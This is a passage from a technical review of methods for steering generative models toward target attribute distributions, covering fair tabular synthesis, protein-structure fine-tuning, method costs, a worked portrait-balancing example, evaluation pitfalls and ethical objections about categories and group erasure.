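The operator can cut the arrow from race to loan approval without retraining by giving the loan generator a race drawn at random instead of the one recorded in the row. The operator can cut only the direct arrow, every path from race to the loan, or every path except those through columns that count as legitimate reasons. For example, a path from education through a résumé to a job may be acceptable, while one from race through a postcode to a loan is not.

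Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families*, showed that the idea isn't specific to GANs. They applied it to nine generators, including a diffusion version with a small denoiser for each column. They trained classifiers on the generated tables and tested them on real people from Adult and from COMPAS, a collection of records of people arrested in Florida, where the outcome is reoffending. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. These are the averages for causal diffusion, which include a version with added privacy noise:

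| Links cut | Adult: gap | Adult: AUC | COMPAS: gap | COMPAS: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.159 | 0.805 | 0.218 | 0.647 |
| Direct arrow only | 0.159 | 0.805 | 0.156 | 0.633 |
| All except legitimate paths | 0.039 | 0.622 | 0.159 | 0.601 |
| All paths | 0.025 | 0.493 | 0.137 | 0.515 |

On Adult, cutting the direct arrow changed nothing, which agrees with the random-column test that the link runs through other columns. Cutting every path almost closed the gap, but the classifier then predicted income no better than chance, so it had little basis for favouring men. Golob and colleagues say causal diffusion produced the fairest tables of the families they tested, but on Adult much of that fairness comes from lost information. When legitimate paths stayed open, generators that fit the joint counts of pairs of columns kept more of both fairness and information, with a gap of 0.125 and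 an AUC of 0.737.

Part of the loss comes from the cut, which gives a trained network combinations of values that never occurred together in the data and forces it to extrapolate. The method also depends on a generator built column by column. An ordinary tabular diffusion model processes the whole row in one network, so it has no separate arrow to cut.

### Tabular diffusion with label inputs

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Balanced Mixed-Type Tabular Data Synthesis with Diffusion Models*, add label inputs to a tabular diffusion model and train it to generate rows for a given outcome, sex and race. When sampling, they draw outcomes at their real frequencies and sensitive attributes at equal frequencies, independently of the outcome. They measure fairness by dividing the lower group's rate of favourable predictions by the higher group's, so 1 is parity.

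Averaged over Adult, COMPAS and a set of bank customers, the ratio was 0.68, compared with 0.46 for classifiers trained on real data and 0.44 for TabSyn, a diffusion model with no fairness method. The AUC was 0.847, compared with 0.860 for TabSyn. On Adult the ratio was only 0.54, so women still received the favourable prediction about half as often as men. Balancing sex against income does not remove differences between men and women in the other columns, and a classifier can still use those differences.

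The gain takes much more computing time than TabSyn needs. The model took 1,214 seconds to generate a table the size of the training set, and TabSyn took 2.7 seconds. An operator could aim for the same combinations of outcome, sex and race by rejection sampling from TabSyn, which would be faster unless it took more than about 450 draws per kept row. Yang and colleagues did not include this comparison.

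They also tested overwriting the sensitive columns with random values. For TabSyn's tables, the ratio barely changed on Adult (0.28 to 0.29) but rose from 0.70 to 0.82 on COMPAS. The shortcut can therefore help, probably where the classifier had been using the sensitive column itself.

Nagesh, Bagheri and Rahmani (*FairDiffuseVQVAE*, 2026) also train a diffusion model with the sensitive attribute as an input, then sample each value half of the time. They state that this gives demographic parity by construction, but it only equalises the numbers of men and women. If the model reproduces data in which 30% of men and 10% of women have a high income, the demographic parity gap is 0.2 however many of each it generates.

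Their average ratio is nevertheless 0.70. Weak learning may explain part of this result, since the average AUC is only 0.708, and it is 0.609 on COMPAS, the dataset with the highest ratio. Their comparison with Yang and colleagues' method is unreliable because they list that method's average ratio as 0.479 instead of the published 0.684. Two of the three figures used to calculate the 0.479 are identical to those for another model, probably because of a copying error. According to the published figures, the two methods are about equally fair and Yang and colleagues' method has a much higher AUC, although the two papers used different classifiers.

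All of this work uses GANs, diffusion models or older statistical generators. According to *Diffusion and Flow Matching Models for Tabular Data* (2025), there is not yet a comparable body of work on flow-matching methods for generating fair tabular data.

### Proteins: matching a distribution found in nature

Protein structure is a fuller example of an attribute that can be measured without a classifier. A protein is a chain of amino acids, parts of which fold into coils called alpha helices or into flatter stretches called beta strands. A program can calculate from the structure what fraction of the chain is in each form. Smith and colleagues applied the fine-tuning method they had also used to balance animal pictures to two protein models. Genie2 is a diffusion model with 15 million parameters, and ESM3-open is a masked language model with 1.4 billion.

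Both models generate too few structures with many beta strands. This is partly because designers of such models reduce the noise during sampling, which makes more of the structures physically plausible but also makes them more alike. The target was the mixture of structures in CATH, a database of natural protein domains.

Two continuous fractions don't fall into groups as men and women do, so Smith and colleagues described the target by cumulative shares. They chose 99 pairs of cutoffs and defined for each pair

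$$h_i(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f_\alpha(x) \le \tau_{\alpha,i} \text{ and } f_\beta(x) \le \tau_{\beta,i}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $f_\alpha$ and $f_\beta$ are the fractions of the chain in helices and strands. Take the cutoffs 0.4 for helices and 0.3 for strands. A structure with 35% helix and 10% strand counts as 1, and one with 10% helix and 50% strand counts as 0. The average of $h_i$ over many samples is the share of structures below both cutoffs, and its target $h_i^*$ is the same share in CATH. Subtracting one such share from another gives the share in a band. For instance, the share below (0.4, 0.3) minus the share below (0.2, 0.3) is the share with 20 to 40% helix and at most 30% strand. Matching all 99 averages therefore roughly matches the whole two-dimensional distribution.

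The fine-tuning works as it did for the animal pictures. Each round generates a batch of structures 100 amino acids long and adjusts the weights to bring the 99 batch averages closer to their targets.

Fine-tuning reduced the symmetrised KL divergence between the model's distribution and CATH's nearly fivefold for Genie2 and about twofold for ESM3-open. The share of failed designs rose for both models, reaching 14% for Genie2. Restoring the sampling noise to its full level also made Genie2's structures more varied, but 74% of them failed. The equivalent change for ESM3-open led to 97% failures. Fine-tuning was thus a much better way to restore the missing structures than undoing the setting that had helped to suppress them.

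The version that rewards individual samples did less well because it depends on finding weights that make a pool of 2,500 generated structures match the target. With 99 cutoffs no such weights existed, so Smith and colleagues had to reduce the number to 15. Rejection sampling has the same limitation, because if no weighting of a pool can match the target, no selection from that pool can either. With 15 cutoffs, the distance to CATH fell twofold for Genie2 and 1.6-fold for ESM3-open, although Genie2 produced fewer failures than with the first version. In simulations, the reward version usually failed above about 30 simultaneous targets, while the first version removed most of the error with up to 1,000.

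The method should also work for a model that generates small molecules if the model can compute the probability of its own samples, since a program can calculate a molecule's weight or count its rings.

### Scans, trajectories, graphs and sound

Medical scans are images, so a diffusion model of chest X-rays has the same access points as one of faces. The labels differ, because hospitals usually record a patient's sex and age and can train a classifier on these records instead of on perceived attributes. A generated scan has no patient file, so the operator still has to infer the attribute from the image and correct for the classifier's mistakes. An encoder trained on scans and radiologists' reports could replace one trained on web captions, but it would capture only the attributes that reports mention. The target should probably cover diseases too, because if a disease is more common in one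 sex, changing the share of women also changes the share of scans that show it.

Luan and colleagues name robotics and graphs as future applications of their optimal-control method, which they tested only on images. The method needs an attribute that changes smoothly with the sample. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, and the operator wants half of the generated paths on each. Let $u$ be the path's sideways distance from the obstacle's centre, positive on the left. A smooth version of "left" is

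$$p(\text{left}\mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ sets how gradual the change is. This needs no trained classifier, but the loophole that lets ten androgynous faces match a gender target is more dangerous here. Ten paths that run straight into the obstacle all have $u = 0$ and probability 0.5, so together they match the target perfectly. An operator should therefore also count the paths on each side and check for collisions.

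A program can count the triangles in a graph, such as a network of friendships, or check whether all its nodes are connected. But an edge is either present or absent, so these properties lack the gradient that guidance needs. Rejection sampling, Smith and colleagues' fine-tuning and Zhu and colleagues' trial runs can still be used because they need only the calculated values.

Sound is closer to face images, because a voice recording has no entry for the speaker's perceived gender or accent. The operator therefore needs a classifier or an encoder trained on recordings and their descriptions. With such an encoder, the adapter of d'Audiffret and colleagues could in principle learn from recordings with added noise as it does from photographs. Their experiments are on images, so its accuracy on sound is unknown.

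## Choosing a method and checking the result

The choice of method depends first on what the operator has access to. Someone who receives only finished samples can only select among them, while someone with the weights, a classifier and the training data can use almost any method. The table shows what each method requires. Compute is given as a multiple of one ordinary sampling run, and the figures for DiffLens and Debias Anything are rough estimates based on the extra computation at each step.

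| What the operator has | Method | Labels needed | Extra training | Cost per sample | New target at run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished samples | Rejection sampling | A classifier, or people to sort the samples | None | The largest density ratio | Yes |
| Input noise of a GAN | Drawing latent vectors by group | Classifier scores for about 50,000 samples | None for the generator | 1 | Yes |
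| Weights and a labelled classifier | Jeffrey guidance | The classifier | None | 3–4 | Yes, perhaps with a new strength |
| Weights and a labelled classifier | Optimal control | The classifier | None | 31–41 with ten rounds | Yes |
| Weights and a labelled classifier | Fine-tuning to a target | The classifier | Fine-tuning | 1 | No |
| Activations | Batch-level guidance | About 1,000 images per value | A linear layer, in minutes | 1.6 | Yes |
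| Activations | DiffLens | About 1,000 images per value | An autoencoder and a linear classifier | About 1 | Only by resetting strengths by hand |
| Activations and an image-text encoder | Score Guidance | None, or eight photographs per value | None | 7.5 with sentences, 2.4 with photographs | Yes |
| Activations and an image-text encoder | Debias Anything | None | An adapter, in about four hours | About 2 | Yes |
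| Training data | Reweighted training | Attribute labels, or a small reference set | A full training run | 1 | No |
| Training data, or labelled samples | An added label input | A label for each image | Fine-tuning | 1 | Yes |

Even the methods that need no labels require a labelled test sample to check the output.

### A worked case

Suppose a diffusion model generates portraits, 30% of men and 3% with eyeglasses. An operator wants 10,000 portraits with half men, half glasses, and no link between the two. The target for each of the four combinations is therefore a quarter. The operator labels a test batch and finds these shares:

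| Combination | Current share | Target | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women without glasses | 69% | 25% | 0.36 |
| Men without glasses | 28% | 25% | 0.89 |
| Men with glasses | 2% | 25% | 12.5 |
| Women with glasses | 1% | 25% | 25 |

Rejection sampling takes 25 draws per kept portrait, or 250,000 draws for 10,000 kept portraits. d'Audiffret and colleagues needed 2.1 to 2.9 hours on one A100 graphics card to generate 10,000 portraits with P2. At the faster rate, 250,000 draws would take a little over two days.

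The separate shares, 30% and 3%, don't determine how many draws selection takes per kept portrait. If women with glasses were only 0.3% of the output, it would take 83.

The number of draws needed falls to 17 if the operator requires only that half the portraits show men and half show glasses, in any combination. The operator can then keep every portrait with glasses and fill the other half with twice as many women as men. But in the resulting set, two thirds of the men wear glasses, compared with one third of the women, so a system trained on this set might learn to treat glasses as a sign of a man.

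Optimal control has little advantage over selection here. With ten rounds, it takes more computation than selection. Luan and colleagues find that 6 to 12 rounds generally suffice, but even six would take 19 to 25 times as much computation as ordinary sampling, which is at best slightly less than selection takes. Selection is also less likely to reduce the variety within each group.

Jeffrey guidance is much faster. But in the test with a joint target in *Towards More General Control of Diffusion Models Using Jeffrey Guidance*, the proportions of the four groups remained far from the target, even though the rarest group started at 4% rather than 1%. Glasses are also hard to detect in the blurred estimate of the clean image that the method relies on.

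Activation editing requires about 1,000 labelled examples of each value. Without the training photographs, finding 1,000 women with glasses takes about 100,000 draws, from which rejection sampling could select 4,000 balanced portraits. Separate predictors for gender and glasses need fewer examples, but they may not control the combinations. D'Audiffret and colleagues tried to generate Black women using the gender and race predictors of Parihar and colleagues, but batch-level guidance did not reach the combined target, so they steered each image individually.

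An image-text encoder avoids the search for examples. For glasses alone, an operator could use the gentle setting of Debias Anything, which reached 37% on P2, and select from its output. That would take 1.35 draws per kept portrait instead of 17. Producing 10,000 portraits would take about eight hours, including four to train the adapter, compared with 35 hours for selection alone. Nobody seems to have tested this combination.

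For the joint target, the operator could write a sentence for each of the four groups, use the sentences to steer a trial batch, and count again. If women with glasses rose from 1% to 10%, and no other group had a larger ratio of target share to current share, selection would take only 2.5 draws on average for each sample kept.

Training makes sense if the operator wants a permanent service. With an added label input, the model needs only one run per portrait. However, there may be too few examples to train on. In a collection like CelebA-HQ, half of the output would depend on the 5% of photographs that show glasses, so the model might keep producing the same few frames and faces. The operator also has to choose when to stop training, and image quality is a poor guide to the proportions. In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, the attribute shares of a small diffusion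 model drifted further from those in the data after 300,000 steps, although its quality score hardly changed.

For a single set of 10,000 portraits, plain selection is probably the best choice. It takes two days of computing but little human effort, and it adds no artefacts. For 100,000 portraits it would take about three weeks on one GPU, so gentle steering followed by selection becomes worth trying.

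### The acceptance test

The operator should measure the result with a classifier that was not used to produce it. The glasses classifier of d'Audiffret and colleagues is very accurate, detecting 96.6% of glasses and wrongly labeling only 0.2% of other faces. But when 3% of portraits have glasses, about 6% of those it labels "glasses" have none. If the operator uses it to select a set in which half the portraits are labeled "glasses", the true share is 47%, but counting with the same classifier would give 50%.

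The usual correction for classifier errors makes this worse, giving 52% when applied to the selected set with the same classifier. The formula assumes the classifier's ordinary error rates, but selection has concentrated the false positives in the set. A second classifier helps to the extent that it makes mistakes on different faces. People should also label a few hundred portraits from each group to reveal any errors the classifiers share.

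The operator can also allow for the errors in advance. In this example, that means selecting images so that 53% are labelled "glasses", so that half of them actually show glasses. D'Audiffret and colleagues suggest trying a similar correction inside the sampling loop in future work.

A perfect score from the classifier that steered the model is weak evidence that the debiasing worked. In one test by Luan and colleagues, that classifier labeled exactly equal numbers of men and women among 960 generated faces.

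FID for the whole set can be good even when the images of a small group are poor, so the operator should compare the generated images of each group separately with real photographs of that group. Every method must be tested on sets of the same size, because FID falls as the number of images grows. For rare combinations of attributes, there may be too few photographs for a meaningful FID, so someone has to look at the generated images instead.

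If the method steers the generator, a second useful comparison is between the men it generates with steering and those it generates without. If steering has preserved the variety among men, both sets should look like random samples from the same population.

**Variety.** The Vendi score measures variety without a reference set and depends little on sample size. In a test by d'Audiffret and colleagues, it was 6.43 with 5,000 images and 6.52 with 50,000, while FID fell from 6.4 to 2.2. More variety is not always an improvement, because broken images also differ from each other. In an early experiment, the same researchers steered only towards rare images. At the strongest setting, the output was much closer to a set of unusual photographs, but artefacts appeared and precision fell from 0.97 to 0.77. Precision is the share of generated images that resemble real ones. When comparing such methods,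 the researchers considered only settings with a precision of at least 0.95. An operator could set a similar minimum for each group.

Debiasing one attribute can change others. On CelebA, steering towards glasses also shifted gender. When Shi and colleagues pushed P2 from about 30% to 70% men, the method of Parihar and colleagues sometimes changed a person's race or the background, and latent editing sometimes made men look older. The operator should therefore also count other attributes, such as age, race, smiling and pose.

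Some of the other attributes should shift, because they were linked to gender or glasses in the original output. The new output should therefore be compared with the original output reweighted to the target distribution, not with the original output itself. Among 40 unchanged attributes, about two will fall outside their 95% intervals by chance, so an unexpected shift needs checking on a new batch.

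**Combinations.** Luan and colleagues give a formula that separates errors in single attributes from links between them. It holds when the target $p^*$ treats the attributes as independent. With $\hat p$ for the measured shares of the combinations and $\hat p_i$ for those of attribute $i$ alone,

$$\text{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,p^*) = \sum_i \text{KL}(\hat p_i\,\|\,p_i^*) + \Big[\sum_i H(\hat p_i) - H(\hat p)\Big]$$

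where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how evenly spread a distribution is. The bracket is zero only if the attributes are independent. In the set that took 17 draws per portrait, men and glasses are each at exactly half, so the first sum is zero. But the bracket is 0.057, and FD over the four combinations is 0.167. Counting gender and glasses separately would miss the problem.

**Other batch sizes.** Batch-level methods can work well at the batch size their developers tested but work poorly or take longer at another. Optimal control needed 0.91 seconds per small image in batches of 8, more than four times as long as in batches of 256. If the quota is half men, a batch of five has to contain two or three, and a program that always rounds down produces 40% men however many batches it runs. DiffLens balances attributes with three or more values only over many batches, so you can't tell from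 a single batch whether it meets the target.

### Which differences in FD are too small

Even a generator that meets the target exactly has a positive FD in a finite sample. If it draws $n$ images independently and the classifier makes no errors, the typical (root-mean-square) value is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\sum_a p^*(a)^2}{n}}$$

For equal shares this gives:

| Images | Two groups | Four groups |
|---|---|---|
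| 500 | 0.032 | 0.039 |
| 1,000 | 0.022 | 0.027 |
| 5,000 | 0.010 | 0.012 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.009 |

When neither of two methods produces an even split, the difference between them is reliable only if their FDs differ by nearly three times the figure for two groups. That threshold is about 0.02 with 10,000 images and 0.06 with 1,000.

By this standard, some published choices are based on noise. Shi and colleagues generated 10,000 images for each setting of DiffLens and got gender FDs of 0.002, 0.005 and 0.008 with 32, 64 and 128 active features. They conclude that more active features make balance harder to achieve. That may be true, but these differences are too small to establish it.

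FD varies less for methods that fill quotas. In the repeated runs of d'Audiffret and colleagues, its standard deviation was at most half the table's value for 5,000 images, so a difference of about 0.015 would be meaningful at that sample size. These figures cover only sampling error. If two classifiers have different error rates, the resulting difference in FD can be much larger, and more images won't reduce it.

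### Why figures from different papers cannot be ranked

Two papers report different scores for P2 before any correction. Shi and colleagues report a gender FD of 0.226 and an FID of 33.4, while d'Audiffret and colleagues report 0.257 and 54.9. The FDs correspond to 34% and 32% men. To estimate the gender split, Shi and colleagues average the probabilities from FairFace, while d'Audiffret and colleagues use corrected counts from a classifier trained on CelebA-HQ. Only d'Audiffret and colleagues use a gender-balanced reference set for FID.

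These choices can matter more than the debiasing method. Both groups tested the batch-level guidance of Parihar and colleagues on P2:

| Who ran the test | FD before | FD after | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 0.226 | 0.048 | 33.4 | 31.3 |
| d'Audiffret and colleagues | 0.257 | 0.043 | 54.9 | 50.1 |

The same method's two final FIDs differ by 19 points, so ranking them together would be misleading. Comparing improvements instead doesn't solve the problem, because balancing the outputs improves FID against a balanced reference set but may not against an unbalanced one.

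Shared evaluation code makes figures from different papers comparable. d'Audiffret and colleagues ran the code of Shi and colleagues on uncorrected Stable Diffusion and got FDs of 0.565 for gender, 0.747 for age and 0.560 for race, compared with published values of 0.564, 0.752 and 0.558. Their FID was 117.1, compared with the published 120.1. An operator who wants to use published figures should first run the same code and reproduce the results for the uncorrected model.

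The attribute categories must match too. Luan and colleagues count people as "senior" from age 50, whereas d'Audiffret and colleagues start the oldest group at 60, so producing equal shares of three age groups is a different task in each paper.

A ranking of methods on one generator may not hold on another. In tests by Shi and colleagues, latent editing almost eliminated the gender imbalance on P2, but on Stable Diffusion it reduced FD only from 0.564 to 0.408. It is safest to compare methods on the operator's own generator, using the same classifier, reference set and number of images for each.

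### The objection to fixed categories

Critics can object that two genders and four races do not describe people accurately, and that a method built on these categories enforces the error. Researchers in the field accept much of this. Shi and colleagues write that such attributes are fluid, depend on social context and are hard to divide into separate classes. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* warns that CelebA's labels reflect the cultural norms of the people who made them.

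One reply is that a generated face belongs to nobody, so a label can't contradict anyone's own identity. The categories only predict how viewers would sort the faces. Without some categories, nobody could detect that 87% of a generator's faces are from one group.

This reply works for measurement but not fully for steering. Several methods mostly move ambiguous faces, and strong guidance pushes faces away from the boundary between groups. Suppose 6% of the original portraits show people whom viewers wouldn't readily call men or women, and only 1% do after steering. The count can still be exactly half and half, so FD would not show the loss. An operator can look for it by comparing the spread of classifier probabilities before and after steering. The operator can also add a third value, "unclear", and set its target to its current share. Rejection sampling could then preserve these faces while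 balancing the others.

Broad racial categories can hide similar losses. Luan and colleagues combine White, Middle Eastern and Latino Hispanic faces into one of their four groups. A generator could meet the target of one quarter for that group without producing a single Middle Eastern face. Finer categories would help but need more labelled examples. For skin tone, an operator could set a target for the whole range of tones instead of using categories, as Smith and colleagues did for protein structure. This seems promising, but no one has tested it on faces.

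### The objection that the same control can erase a group

d'Audiffret and colleagues, who raise this objection to their own method, reply that every other method of controlling attributes can also set a group's share to zero, including those that use labels.

If a generator produces 30% men, removing all the men by selection takes 1.43 draws per kept portrait, while balancing men and women takes 1.67. Anyone with the finished images and a classifier can remove a group this way, so withholding the newer methods would prevent very little misuse.

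Blocking extreme targets would also block legitimate uses. For example, Parihar and colleagues used generated faces that all showed Black people to repair their race classifier. Shi and colleagues likewise mention producing data for under-represented groups as a reason to generate very uneven proportions.

Disclosure is a more practical safeguard. An operator can publish the target, the categories and the measured shares with the images, and anyone who receives the images can recount them. Disclosure does not remove the risk, noted by Luan and colleagues, that a set looks balanced in some attributes but has hidden harmful properties in others. For example, if half of the people in a set are women but nearly all of those women are young, a recipient would notice only by counting age and gender together.
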